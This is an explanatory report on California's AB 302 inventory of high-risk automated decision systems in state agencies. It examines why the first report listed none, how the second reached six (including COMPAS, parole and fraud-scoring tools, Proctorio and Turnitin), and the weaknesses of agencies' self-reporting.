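# California's disclosure of high-risk automated decision systems in state government

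## The June 2026 disclosure and the law that required it

California's state agencies use software to score, sort and flag people in decisions about prison programs, parole, unemployment benefits and university exams. State law calls such software an automated decision system. A 2023 statute, Assembly Bill 302 (AB 302), requires the California Department of Technology to compile an inventory of the "high-risk" systems and report on it to the Legislature every year. A system is high-risk if it helps make decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone's life.

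On June 12, 2026, the California Department of Technology released its second report, the *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*. It listed six high-risk systems that agencies were using, one in development, and one that a university campus had tried and dropped. The first report, released seventeen months earlier, had listed none (California Department of Technology, 2025).

Three public bodies use the six systems. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation runs the state's prisons and supervises people on parole. The Employment Development Department pays unemployment insurance. California State University is a university system separate from the University of California.

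- **COMPAS** (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions): corrections staff use it to score a prisoner's needs, such as drug treatment, and to draw up a rehabilitation plan.
- **California Static Risk Assessment**: the corrections department uses it to estimate, from age, gender and criminal record, how likely a person is to incur a felony arrest within three years of release to parole.
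- **Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System**: parole agents get from it a recommended level of sanction for a violation, and a recommendation to keep someone on parole or discharge them.
- **Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect**: the employment department uses it to sort unemployment claims into high, medium and low risk of fraud.
- **Proctorio**: California State University uses it to monitor students during remote exams and flag possible cheating.
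- **Turnitin's AI writing detection tool**: the university uses it to estimate whether generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) wrote a student's assignment.

The San Diego broadcaster KPBS published *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), its copy of a story by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, on Monday, June 15. The words "admits" and "failed to report" in the headline are CalMatters' own. The Department of Technology used neither and attributed the higher count to closer questioning of agencies. The harsher wording seems fair for COMPAS, at least. The corrections department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, as CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson pointed out, and it answered the first survey. But the omission began with the corrections department, and the Department of Technology passed on the answers it received.

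The inventory uses several technical terms. A *risk score* is a number or level that ranks people or claims by the estimated chance of some outcome, such as fraud or recidivism. Recidivism is a return to crime after release, which researchers measure by a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period. A *false positive* is a person or claim that a system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster. In a *validation study*, researchers test how well a tool's scores match what later happened to the people it scored. An *override* is a recorded decision by staff to depart from the system's recommendation.

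### What AB 302 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 302 on October 13, 2023. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Department of Technology* (2023), added one section, 11546.45.5, to the state's Government Code. The section's effect depends mostly on two definitions, one nested inside the other.

The outer definition, of an automated decision system, has four parts:

1. The system is a computational process that derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
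2. It issues "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
3. Someone uses that output to assist or replace human discretion.
4. The result materially affects natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies.

A high-risk system meets all of these criteria and also affects decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect". Lawmakers gave six fields as examples: housing or accommodations, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. In their inventory entries, agencies call the relevant field the impact area.

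The words "assist" and "including" make these definitions broader than a quick reading suggests. Because of "assist", a system counts even if a person makes every final decision, so an agency cannot take a tool off the list merely by having staff review its output. Because of "including", systems outside the six listed fields can also count. The employment department entered "unemployment insurance benefits" as its impact area, which is not one of the six, and the California Department of Technology accepted the entry. Yet in the same report, the Department of Technology remarked that the six categories leave out other areas, such as "tax-related" systems. An agency could take that as permission to leave out a tax system, but under the statute's wording that would be a mistake if the system met the other conditions and the decision had a legal effect on a person.

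Nor does a system have to be AI in the current sense of the word. The static risk assessment is a statistical formula that works from a criminal record, and it qualifies because statistical modeling is enough. Generative AI qualifies too. In its guidance to agencies, the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the department worked through three invented cases that all count as high-risk:

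- AI that recommends approving or denying a benefit, where staff rely on the recommendation;
- generative AI that ranks job applications, where an employee uses the rank to advance or reject candidates;
- a statistical model that matches a person to a crime, where police use the match to obtain an arrest warrant.

Lawmakers also listed technologies that never count: spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools, calculators, databases, datasets and other compilations of data. Most of these are routine office tools, excluded so that they don't fill up the inventory. The exclusion for compilations of data is harder to apply, because many scoring tools begin as a database with some analysis added, and the statute has no test for when a database becomes a scoring tool.

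The code has changed slightly since 2023. Another bill, AB 2885, gave California a uniform definition of artificial intelligence, which has opened the section since January 1, 2025. The California Government Code's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, of varying autonomy, that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Adding this definition moved the later paragraphs down by one, so the first report cites paragraph (a)(4) for the definition of a high-risk system and the second cites (a)(5). Both paragraphs have the same wording, so a change in the legal standard does not explain the jump from zero to six. A copy of the section that the legal database Counsel Stack stored in May 2026 has the same text.

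The duty to report applies to every "state agency", which the law defines to include every state office, department, division and bureau, California State University, the Board of Parole Hearings, and the licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs. The definition excludes the University of California, the Legislature, the courts and all other boards. "Board" is defined broadly to include any commission, committee, council, association or authority of more than one person whose members the Governor or the Legislature appoints.

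For each system, the inventory must describe:

- the decisions that the system can make or support, the intended benefits, and the alternatives;
- the results of any research on how well the system and its alternatives work;
- the categories of data and personal information that go into its decisions;
- the measures in place, "if any", against risks such as security breaches and inaccurate, biased or unfairly discriminatory decisions.

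The Legislature gave five examples of measures for the last item: accuracy metrics, cybersecurity controls, privacy controls, risk assessments or audits, and a process for contesting a decision. All five are optional, so California State University's entries for Proctorio and Turnitin comply with the section even though they include no accuracy metric or bias audit.

The inventory also has to cover systems that an agency has proposed or is developing or buying. The Legislature set a deadline of September 1, 2024 for the inventory and January 1, 2025 for the first report, with another report due every January 1 after that. Each report goes to two legislative committees, the Senate's on Governmental Organization and the Assembly's on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The duty lapses on January 1, 2029. Senator Cabaldon's SB 719 would have extended it to 2032, but lawmakers replaced the bill's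 contents, and it became law on June 30, 2026 as a measure on remote access to cars' location data (CalMatters, *SB 719*, 2026).

### What the text omits

The section places duties only on the California Department of Technology, which "shall conduct" a comprehensive inventory and "shall submit" a report. No clause requires agencies to respond to the inventory. The department tells agencies that they must respond, even if they have nothing to declare, which is a sensible reading because the inventory could not be comprehensive otherwise. But the section gives the department no way to compel a response and sets no penalty for failing to respond or responding incorrectly. When six agencies did not respond to the first survey, the department sent reminder emails and planned to approach their executives.

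The department released the second report more than five months after its own deadline of January 1, 2026, and the section sets no consequence for a late report.

There is also no audit that checks an agency's "none" against its contracts, regulations or public statements. Under the department's guidance, agencies that want help interpreting the definition must ask their own lawyers. In its second report, the department described a "federated governance model" in which each agency makes its own determinations, so the agency that bought and uses a system also decides whether to disclose it.

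The required contents do not include how many people a system affects, how often it makes errors, when the agency began using it, what it costs or who sold it. Some entries include part of this information anyway, as when a product's name identifies the vendor. The section does not require an agency to tell prisoners, claimants or students that a system scored them, or to stop using a system that performs badly.

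Some of this was probably deliberate. In January 2026, Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in *Department of Technology* (2026), their analysis of SB 719, that the aim had been simply to make state use of these systems visible before regulating it further. Critics doubt that this first step works on its own. A commentary published by CalMatters (2026) that July argued that regulation through transparency fails even to tell the public what the government is doing.

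The enacted text also omits a requirement that the bill's author, Assembly Member Chris Ward, a Democrat, had described to committees in both houses, and this omission is harder to explain as deliberate. Ward told them the bill would require the Department of Technology to establish guidelines for identifying high-risk systems. Under such a requirement, the department would have had to say in advance which kinds of tools counted as high-risk, and agencies would have had less freedom to decide that their own tools didn't qualify.

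### How the bill became law

Ward introduced AB 302 in January 2023. The Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group for racial and economic justice, was the bill's sponsor, meaning that it proposed and promoted the bill. The case for the bill rested largely on failures in other states. Legislative staff described these failures in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Department of Technology* (2023), an analysis for a March hearing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Department of Technology* (2023), for a July hearing.

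In Michigan, an automated system with little staff oversight wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Many paid heavy fines, and some went bankrupt or lost their homes. Fewer than 8 percent of the charges held up on appeal. In Arkansas, an algorithm the state adopted in 2016 to allocate Medicaid benefits inappropriately cut care for an estimated 19 percent of beneficiaries. Courts found that people could not effectively challenge the cuts because they had no way of knowing what information the cuts were based on. The Arkansas case is the better argument for an inventory, since secrecy was part of the harm. Michigan's problem was how little oversight the system had, and it is not clear that listing it in a yearly report would have prevented the false accusations.

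Senate staff added examples from California, including CalWIN, a system through which people apply for food, medical and cash assistance. Programmers had translated policy into code incorrectly, so the system improperly stopped some people's benefits and denied Medicaid to foster children. It is not clear that AB 302 would cover a system like that, because an incorrectly coded rule is not machine learning or statistical modeling, and calling it data analytics is a stretch. A simple program that applies eligibility rules can fall outside the definition even though it can do as much damage as a predictive model.

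The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Oakland Privacy, the TechEquity Collaborative and several other civil liberties and technology groups supported AB 302. Nobody registered opposition. This consensus was unusual, since more demanding bills on the subject had fared poorly. AB 2269, a 2020 bill that would have made businesses continually test their decision systems for bias, died in committee. AB 13, from 2021, was the closest to AB 302 in subject. It would have required a company selling a high-risk system to the state to submit an impact assessment, and the agency buying it to file an accountability report with the Department of Technology. Legislators stripped out the text and used the bill for another topic. AB 331, which would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee the year AB 302 passed.

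The inventory's expected cost is less clear. The two policy committees' analyses give no dollar figure. Both houses' appropriations committees placed the bill on their suspense files, which hold bills with a significant expected cost for a later decision, and then released it. The final bill carried no appropriation, so it gave the Department of Technology no new money to conduct the surveys.

No member voted against the bill at any stage. LegiScan's record of the bill, *Department of Technology* (2023), shows that it passed the Senate 39 to 0 on September 13 and the Assembly 80 to 0 the next day. The lack of opposing votes probably reflects how little the bill required of anyone outside the Department of Technology.

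The same committee papers, which were public a year before agencies answered the first survey, also show what legislators expected the inventory to contain. In his statement, Ward mentioned state systems that detect fraud in unemployment and tax filings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named COMPAS and noted its use in California's prisons. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee thought high-risk systems would likely include tools for deciding eligibility for public benefits, screening applicants for state jobs and predicting recidivism.

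## The first inventory: why it found no high-risk systems

The official account of the 2024 survey is the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), which has six pages of text followed by a list of agencies and a copy of AB 302. The department started with a master list of 204 state agencies. It emailed their information officers, who manage each agency's technology, and asked them to submit an inventory through a data entry form. The form included the legal definition of a high-risk system, and each officer had to decide whether any of the agency's tools met it.

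It is unclear whether the form also included the definition of an automated decision system, the part of the statute that mentions scores. An officer who saw only the high-risk definition could easily have missed that an old statistical score counts.

Agencies had until August 30, 2024, to reply. The department sent weekly reminders before the deadline and one more afterwards to agencies that had not replied. A few agencies asked for extra time. The department also surveyed at least one organization that the statute does not cover. Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, replied, although CalMatters reported that it had no duty to do so.

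The department counted 198 replies, a response rate of 97 percent. The same report elsewhere gives the number as 197, which looks like a slip because the breakdown adds up to 198: all 140 executive departments, 19 of 22 constitutional departments, 22 of 24 California State University entries and 17 of 18 independent bodies. The six that did not reply were the Secretary of State, the university's East Bay and San Marcos campuses, the California State Summer School for the Arts, the Historical Records Advisory Board and the Uniform Construction Cost Accounting Commission.

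These gaps do not explain why the inventory found no high-risk systems. No respondent reported one, and the respondents included the corrections department, the Board of Parole Hearings, the employment department, the university chancellor's office and 21 of the university's 23 campuses.

In the body of its report, the Department of Technology wrote that no agency had reported using a high-risk automated decision system (ADS), which was true. In the executive summary, it wrote that the inventory "revealed no high-risk ADS being used by State agencies", a much stronger claim that the survey could not support. Both statements concern only systems in use, although AB 302 also covers systems that agencies have proposed or are developing or buying.

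Most of the remaining text is general advice about the benefits and risks of automated decisions. The department gives fraud detection as an example of a useful predictive system, and the employment department's product detects fraud.

### How the result came to light

The report is dated January 2025. In May 2025 the department gave a copy to CalMatters, whose story contrasted the report's count of zero high-risk systems with tools the state was known to have used, including COMPAS and the fraud scores behind a mass suspension of unemployment benefits in 2020.

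Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the Department of Technology knew only what agencies reported to it. Even when an agency had a contract for a system, Porat said, "we don't know how or if they're using it". Asked whether the corrections and employment departments' algorithms qualified as high-risk, Porat said it was up to agencies to interpret the law.

This is a fair description of how the survey worked, but a poor excuse in the case of the corrections department. State prison regulations require both COMPAS and the California Static Risk Assessment, according to the entries the California Department of Technology published in 2026. The Department of Technology could have learned from the regulations, without inspecting any contracts, that the prisons were using both tools, and then asked the corrections department why it had answered "no".

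Deirdre Mulligan, who directs the UC Berkeley Center for Law & Technology and helped develop AI policy for the Biden administration, was surprised by the result. The statute mentions systems that produce scores, and tools that assign risk scores are common. Samantha Gordon, chief program officer of the advocacy group TechEquity, said agencies should broaden their idea of high risk if it left out the algorithm behind the 2020 suspension. Gordon thought an ordinary Californian would consider losing unemployment benefits at Christmas a real risk to someone's livelihood. TechEquity was not neutral, since it had supported AB 302 and was campaigning for stricter rules, but Gordon's reading fits the statute and the Department of Technology's guidance, which treats benefit recommendations as high-risk.

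After the first report, Victoria Copeland, a research fellow at UCLA, and Stevie Glaberson, of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, filed a public records request for the underlying data. They described the result in a CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026). The Department of Technology sent them one spreadsheet, which had a column labeled "Is ADS used" and the word "no" for each agency. Copeland and Glaberson saw no evidence that the department had inquired further.

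A records request can miss phone calls and meetings, so this alone does not prove that nobody followed up. But the department's account of the survey is consistent with there having been no follow-up. The department described sending reminders to agencies that had not yet answered, and mentioned no questions to agencies that had answered "no".

Taken literally, the column label means that agencies denied using any automated decision systems, high-risk or not. That would be even harder to believe than the published result, and it conflicts with the first report, in which the Department of Technology wrote that it helps agencies with their automated decision systems "regardless of their risk level". Perhaps "ADS" in the label meant only high-risk systems.

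### The conflict with the cost estimates

While agencies were reporting no high-risk systems, legislative staff were predicting that regulating such systems would be very expensive. In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, was trying to pass AB 2930. The bill would have required organizations to assess automated tools for discrimination before using them to make "consequential decisions" about people. CalMatters reported that appropriations committee staff, in three analyses, estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions.

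A person familiar with the analyses, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously, saw little difference between a consequential decision in the bill and a high-risk system in the inventory. The source questioned how it could cost that much to assess systems that did not exist, and concluded that somebody was lying. The staff who wrote the analyses did not respond to CalMatters.

Porat could not fully explain the conflict, but suggested that agencies might be considering future systems that had not met the survey's definition. Mulligan also thought the estimates could reflect such plans. This explanation has some support, since in 2025 the state's health and human services agency told legislative staff that it expected the relevant systems to become more common in the coming years.

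But the explanation has two problems. AB 302 already covers proposed systems, so any plan definite enough for an agency to estimate its cost should probably have been in the inventory. And AB 2930 was partly about existing tools. According to the bill's digest in CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), earlier versions would have required state agencies to submit, by January 1, 2026, a list of the tools they had first deployed before 2025, so its drafters evidently expected there to be some.

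A better explanation is that the bills covered far more than the inventory did. Maureen Mahoney, a policy official at the California Privacy Protection Agency, explained to the agency's board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) that the July 2024 version of AB 2930 applied to businesses, nonprofits and local governments as well as the state. The bill also listed many kinds of decision that AB 302 does not mention, such as access to utilities, legal services and voting.

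The two laws still overlapped substantially. The bill's list included parole decisions and detecting student cheating, and agencies declared several systems with these uses in 2026. The bill was narrower than AB 302 in one respect, because it exempted fraud detection technology. That exemption might well have covered the employment department's tool.

Legislative staff believed that such tools were common. In July 2024, eight weeks before the survey deadline, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 892* (2024), an analysis of a state purchasing bill, stated that California's government "regularly uses" automated tools for consequential decisions. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), for August 31, the day after the deadline, quoted fiscal staff who thought the number of systems that AB 2930 would regulate was "surely very large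 and growing". AB 2930, which died on the Senate floor that day, would also have covered private companies' systems, so the second remark is weaker evidence of state use than it looks.

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, a similar bill, and this time staff broke the costs down. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) includes these estimates:

| Who would pay | Estimated cost of complying with AB 1018 | In the 2024 survey? |
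|---|---|---|
| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year | No |
| Courts | Likely hundreds of millions a year | No |
| University of California's health system | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year | No |
| State Water Board | Likely millions a year | No |
| Twelve health and human services departments | Low millions to low tens of millions a year | Yes |
| State Controller's Office | About $1.4 million in each of the first two years, then $761,000 a year | Yes |
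| All affected state agencies together | Possibly hundreds of millions a year | Mostly |

Courts and local governments account for much of the total, and the survey did not cover either. This explains only part of the contradiction, because staff thought that state agencies alone might face costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A different definition of the technology cannot explain the rest, because AB 1018 used the existing legal definition of an automated decision system.

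The figure for state agencies is uncertain, though. The amounts that individual departments gave fall far short of it, and the Controller's Office was estimating what it would need if it adopted such a system. Some of the expense would also come from the bill's duties, such as notices, appeals and outside audits, which can make even a few systems costly. The State Water Board complained that the definition was vague enough to include Excel workbooks, and added the cost of treating them as regulated systems. An agency that expects a new burden has good reason to read a definition broadly when it estimates the cost, but no such reason when it fills in a survey. This difference in incentives seems to me a more likely source of the conflict than a large number of hidden systems.

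In August 2025 the Assembly's fiscal staff had to estimate the cost of SB 7, a bill on automated decisions in the workplace. The inventory's count of zero was supposed to help with such estimates, but it did not. In the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7* (2025), the staff wrote that the incidence of such systems in state agencies "is unknown", although every agency that replied to the survey had reported no high-risk systems in employment or any other field. They used a hypothetical example instead, in which ten state bodies would each have to hire two people at about $150,000 apiece, for a total of $3 million a year.

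Bauer-Kahan gave some weight to the inventory's finding of no high-risk systems. She told CalMatters (2025) that the estimates for AB 1018 surprised her because she understood from its earlier reporting that the state did not use such systems widely. She misread that coverage, in which CalMatters reported that agencies *said* they used none and questioned whether this was true. Her committee's staff had written a year earlier that the state used these tools regularly.

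### The unreleased generative AI inventory

In late 2023, Newsom ordered the Department of Technology to compile a second list, an inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI by executive branch agencies. CalMatters asked for a copy in 2025, but the department declined. Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, called sharing it an unnecessary security risk. It is unclear whether the department has published it since.

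The two inventories use different definitions of high risk. In its guidance, the California Department of Technology tells agencies that they must answer the AB 302 survey even if they have already filed a form for high-risk generative AI. The secret list would probably not have revealed the prison tools, since a formula that scores a criminal record does not generate text or images. But the list could still have helped the department check survey answers. If an agency had declared a generative AI system that affected people's jobs or benefits but answered "no" to the AB 302 survey, the department would have had grounds to ask why.

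The security argument is hard to assess without the document. Details of a system's defenses could help an attacker, but a list of names and purposes seems much less dangerous. The second AB 302 report contains names, purposes and a general description of security controls for every system in use.

### Why agencies answered "no"

Concealment is the most serious possible explanation, and the employment department's conduct gives the best grounds for suspecting it. In 2025 the department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the algorithm from 2020, saying that information about its fraud detection could help criminals. A year later it declared a fraud-scoring product in the second inventory, including the product's name and the types of data it uses, so it is hard to see why it could not have answered the question. But the 2026 entry has no start date, so it does not show whether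 the department was using the product when it answered the first survey. Secrecy is also different from a deliberate false answer, and the only person known to have alleged lying was CalMatters' anonymous source, who was talking about the conflict with the cost estimates.

The corrections department is unlikely to have been hiding its tools. They were in public regulations, and legislative staff had discussed COMPAS when AB 302 was still a bill. The department also named them to the Legislature, in a response to AB 1018 that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced. It said that it did not use any platforms it considered to be automated decision systems and expected no immediate costs. But it said it used "several risk assessment tools", including COMPAS, the California Static Risk Assessment and the Static-99R, which it uses to assess sex offenders before parole. It warned that the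 cost could be significant if someone interpreted the bill to include these tools.

The corrections department's 2025 answer is the best available evidence of what went wrong. It came a year after the survey, so it does not directly show what the department was thinking in August 2024. But the department gave the same answer both times, under the same basic definition, and in 2025 it clearly knew about the tools. It had apparently decided that a risk assessment tool was not an automated decision system. The statute does not support that distinction, and the department abandoned it for the second inventory.

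Other answers may have come from people who did not know how their agencies used these systems. The survey went to technology managers, who may not know how staff use a program's output. At a university, an information officer may not know which exam tools individual instructors rely on. This explanation is plausible for California State University, but there is no direct evidence for it. It can explain the corrections department's answer only if the officer who filled in the form was unaware of tools that the prisons use on most of the people they hold.

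The lack of any incentive to report probably affected every agency. An agency that answered "no" had nothing more to submit. Under the Department of Technology's guidance, as it stood in August 2026, an agency with high-risk systems must make a separate submission for each one, with all the details the statute requires. Declaring a system also risked bad publicity, while a wrong "no" carried no penalty. This doesn't prove that any officer answered dishonestly, but "no" was the easier answer where the definition left room for doubt.

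The evidence therefore suggests that the corrections department, at least, read the law narrowly, and nobody at the Department of Technology challenged that reading. It remains uncertain why the employment department and the university answered "no".

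## The second inventory: how the count rose to six

For its second survey, the California Department of Technology contacted 182 state agencies, 22 fewer than the 204 it contacted the first time. The drop comes from a change in how it counted California State University. The first list had separate entries for the university's 23 campuses and its chancellor's office, while the second had a single entry for the whole university, which reduced the count by 23. The second list also added one agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency.

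The merger makes the survey less informative. In 2024 readers could see that the East Bay and San Marcos campuses had not replied. Readers can no longer tell when a campus has not replied, and the entries for Proctorio and Turnitin do not name the campuses that use them.

Of the 182 agencies, 175 submitted surveys and the department excused the other seven. Larger bodies had answered for four of these; the Governor's Office, for example, replied for its Office of Tribal Affairs. The Historical Records Advisory Board was no longer active, and Visit California turned out not to be a state agency under the law. The State Compensation Insurance Fund cited a provision that exempts it from that chapter of the Government Code, although it had answered the first survey. The fund's absence is the most likely to matter, because an insurer could plausibly use software that scores claims.

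Every agency that the California Department of Technology considered obliged to reply did so, including the Secretary of State, which had not answered in 2024. But the better response rate does not explain the higher count, since the department's first list shows that all three agencies with systems in use had replied the first time.

### From fifteen systems to eight

As before, each agency's information officer decided whether any of its systems met the legal definition. This time the department followed up on each declared system by checking that the submission was complete, preparing questions and meeting with the agency. The department added the system to the inventory if the agency confirmed that it was high-risk, and explained how to amend the submission if the agency decided that it was not.

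The follow-up rested on four questions:

1. Has the agency turned on the automated features, and does it use them?
2. Does the system materially affect natural persons in a legal or similarly significant way?
3. Which areas of life does it affect, whether or not they are among the six in the statute?
4. Do staff use a simplified output to make an immediate decision, or is the output more complex and part of a longer review before anyone acts?

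The department wrote that it derived these questions from the statute, but the first and fourth could narrow the law if an agency treated them as strict tests. AB 302 covers systems that are proposed or still in development, which are not yet in use. It also covers any output that assists a decision, whether or not the decision is immediate. An agency could read the fourth question as allowing it to leave out any tool whose score goes to a human reviewer.

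A strict reading of the questions would have removed much of the final list. The employment department described its fraud score as one of many factors, and the university wrote that its practices require a person to review every submission Turnitin flags before any discipline. Both systems stayed on the list, as did a cannabis packaging checker still in development. The department evidently did not read the questions that strictly, but an agency deciding on its own whether to declare a system might.

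Besides the eight systems in the final inventory, six other agencies had declared seven more between them and then withdrawn them. Agencies therefore put forward at least fifteen systems, and nearly half came off the list. (The June CalMatters story, which the San Francisco broadcaster KQED also republished, mentions six withdrawn systems, but six is the number of agencies. The Department of Transportation withdrew two.)

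Ten agencies declared at least one system, and 165 declared none. The department published a written reason for each of the seven withdrawals and said it agreed with the outcomes. It published no reasons for the 165 agencies. A reader can judge whether the Department of Transportation was right to leave out its traffic software, but not whether the Highway Patrol, the Department of Social Services or the Franchise Tax Board was right to report no systems.

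The department's summary of the eight systems is also a little misleading because it says three of them assess "rehabilitative needs", apparently meaning the three corrections tools. Only COMPAS is a needs assessment. The static risk assessment predicts arrests, and the parole system recommends sanctions and discharge decisions, which most people would find more worrying.

### Why the count rose

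CalMatters wrote that, according to the department's report, the department had found more systems because it evaluated agencies' responses more thoroughly, including by meeting with and questioning them. But the report described the questioning without giving any reason for the increase, and it did not explain the answers from 2024. It noted only that it was the first of the department's reports to identify any high-risk systems.

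Closer questioning is also a weak explanation, because the department interviewed only agencies that had already reported a system. An interview could confirm an entry or lead the agency to remove it, but it could not catch a wrong "no" from an agency that had declared nothing. If the corrections department had answered "no" again, nothing in the method would have prompted a call. Copeland and Glaberson made much the same criticism in their CalMatters commentary. The only effect the department documented was that the follow-up shortened the list.

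CalMatters could still be partly right. The Department of Technology let agencies submit a supplementary response after the deadline if they had another system to report. The corrections department might have declared COMPAS, discussed it with the Department of Technology and then realized that its parole system counted too. The Department of Technology did not identify which systems, if any, were reported this way. It also answered agencies' questions while the survey was open, so it may have persuaded some of them to report systems before they submitted anything. But a supplementary round does not explain why three public bodies that had reported nothing in 2024 now reported systems.

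Press attention is a plausible reason for two of them. In May 2025 CalMatters named COMPAS and the employment department's fraud scoring as surprising omissions, and the corrections and employment departments account for four of the six systems in use. The timing roughly fits, since the university's submission mentions that a campus ended a hiring trial in October 2025, so agencies were still writing or revising some entries months after the story.

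There are two problems with attributing the change to publicity, however. The story did not mention Proctorio or Turnitin. Judging by its response to AB 1018, the corrections department also seems to have kept its old position for a while after the story appeared.

Clearer instructions could explain the higher count. Two worked examples in the California Department of Technology's guidance, on benefits and policing, resemble the systems that agencies later declared. The policing example should have made it obvious to the corrections department that a formula can qualify without being AI. The guidance would be a strong explanation if it was new in 2025, but it is undated, so it is unclear whether agencies already had it when they answered the first survey.

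The university's switch to a single entry may have mattered more than any of this. In 2024, each of 22 information officers had to decide whether their own campus or office had anything to declare. With one response for the whole university, a tool belongs on the list if any campus uses it, and one person recognizing it as high-risk may be enough to get it listed.

The explanation therefore probably differs by agency. The most important change was at the corrections department, which accounted for half of the systems in use. The department had known about its tools all along but had to accept that the law covered them, and it remains unclear why it did so.

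### Which systems the state failed to report

Part of the increase is new activity. The university began its hiring trial in the spring of 2025, so the first survey could not have included it. Showing that an agency failed to report one of the six systems in use requires evidence that it was using the system by the survey deadline of August 30, 2024. According to CalMatters, agencies were supposed to report systems they had used within the past year, so evidence of use long before the survey is not enough unless the use continued.

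The inventory entries do not include start dates. The other evidence is much better for some systems than for others:

| System | Evidence of use by August 2024 | Did the agency fail to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | In use for at least a decade by 2026; legislative staff named it in 2023 | Yes |
| California Static Risk Assessment | State regulations require it; the corrections department named it to the Legislature in 2025 | Very likely |
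| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | State regulations require one of its two tools, which university researchers have evaluated | Likely |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | The employment department used the company's fraud scores in 2020 | Possibly |
| Proctorio | The inventory entry does not settle it | Depends on when campuses adopted it |
| Turnitin's AI writing detection tool | The inventory entry does not settle it | Depends on when campuses adopted it |

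The charge is proven for COMPAS. CalMatters reported that the prisons had used the tool for at least a decade, and linked to the corrections department's own recidivism report on people released in the 2011–12 fiscal year. It is also certain that the department answered "no" in 2024.

The evidence for the other two corrections tools is less direct. According to the static risk assessment's entry, researchers at the University of California, Irvine have revalidated its automated scoring, which suggests the tool has been in use for some time. The parole system uses the static risk score as an input, and the same university has evaluated how parole agents use the system's sanctions tool. The corrections department probably had both tools by the end of August 2024, but these entries alone don't prove it.

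The employment department's case depends on what happened between 2020 and 2025. It used Thomson Reuters scores in 2020, well outside the year the survey covered. In May 2025 it refused to tell CalMatters whether it was still using the algorithm. The product it declared in 2026 comes from the same company but may not be the same system. Continuous use seems more likely than dropping the company's product and later returning to it, but that is a guess about how agencies usually behave.

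For the two university tools, proof would require evidence that a campus which answered the survey had used one of them in the year before the deadline. East Bay and San Marcos did not answer, so their use would not count. Turnitin's tool cannot be much older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but campuses still had well over a year to adopt it before the survey.

The CalMatters headline referred to "systems", in the plural, that the state had failed to report, but the story identified only COMPAS as one that had been in use for years. The plural is probably right, because the evidence for the static risk assessment is strong.

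### The federated model

Under the California Department of Technology's federated model, each agency makes the final decision on whether to declare a system and whether to withdraw one it has declared. The department has some influence. In five of the seven withdrawal statements, the agency mentioned consulting the department before deciding. But the department did not describe what would happen if it disagreed with an agency.

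A good practical argument for this model is that agencies know how they use their own software. The California Science Center, a state museum, first declared a security system and then confirmed with its operations managers that the automated features were turned off. The Department of Technology would not have known that from reading the contract. Porat had made the same point about contracts in 2025.

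This is a reason to ask agencies about their systems, but not to accept every answer. AB 302 requires the department to conduct a comprehensive inventory but largely lets it choose the method, so the law doesn't prevent it from questioning an agency that declares no systems. It also wouldn't have to interview all 165. Many are small bodies, such as the Acupuncture Board and the Landscape Architects Technical Committee, that seem unlikely to have much to declare. The department could have started with the large agencies that decide on benefits, licenses and taxes.

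Under the federated model, the inventory can be only as good as each agency's search for its own systems. California State University, Bakersfield, recently set up a procedure for that search. The campus put an inventory of AI and other automated software on a faculty senate committee's agenda on August 26, 2025, a year after the first survey (CSU Bakersfield, 2025). Its president approved a resolution on the subject on May 28, 2026, about two weeks before the state released its second inventory. The campus had answered the 2024 survey well before it had this procedure.

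CSU Bakersfield's web page *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems* explains the campus's procedure. Faculty and staff use an online form to report any tool that may influence an important decision about a student, job applicant or employee through automated scores, rankings or recommendations. The page's examples include academic misconduct cases, admissions, financial aid and hiring. Qualifying systems then go through the chancellor's office into the university's inventory. According to the campus's resolution, its chief information officer must submit a report even if no systems qualify.

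The page also advises staff, "When in doubt, report or ask." The state survey created the opposite incentive, because "no" was the easier answer in a doubtful case. Bakersfield also assures staff that reporting a tool does not mean the campus will prohibit it, which removes one reason not to report it.

The main weakness is in the resolution, which requires faculty to disclose systems that are "institutionally adopted or centrally supported" and does not require prior approval for software they choose under their academic freedom. An instructor who signs up for an AI detector independently might not have to disclose it, even though an information officer is least likely to know about this kind of use. The web page's broader request to faculty and staff may bring in some of these tools, but it is not a requirement.

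A second campus, San José State University, asks for more than AB 302 requires. *Autonomous Decision Systems*, a short notice to its staff, calls for a form for every automated decision system they use or plan to use, whether or not it is high-risk. This would produce more paperwork, but staff wouldn't have to judge whether a decision is serious enough before reporting a tool.

### A late report and the next survey

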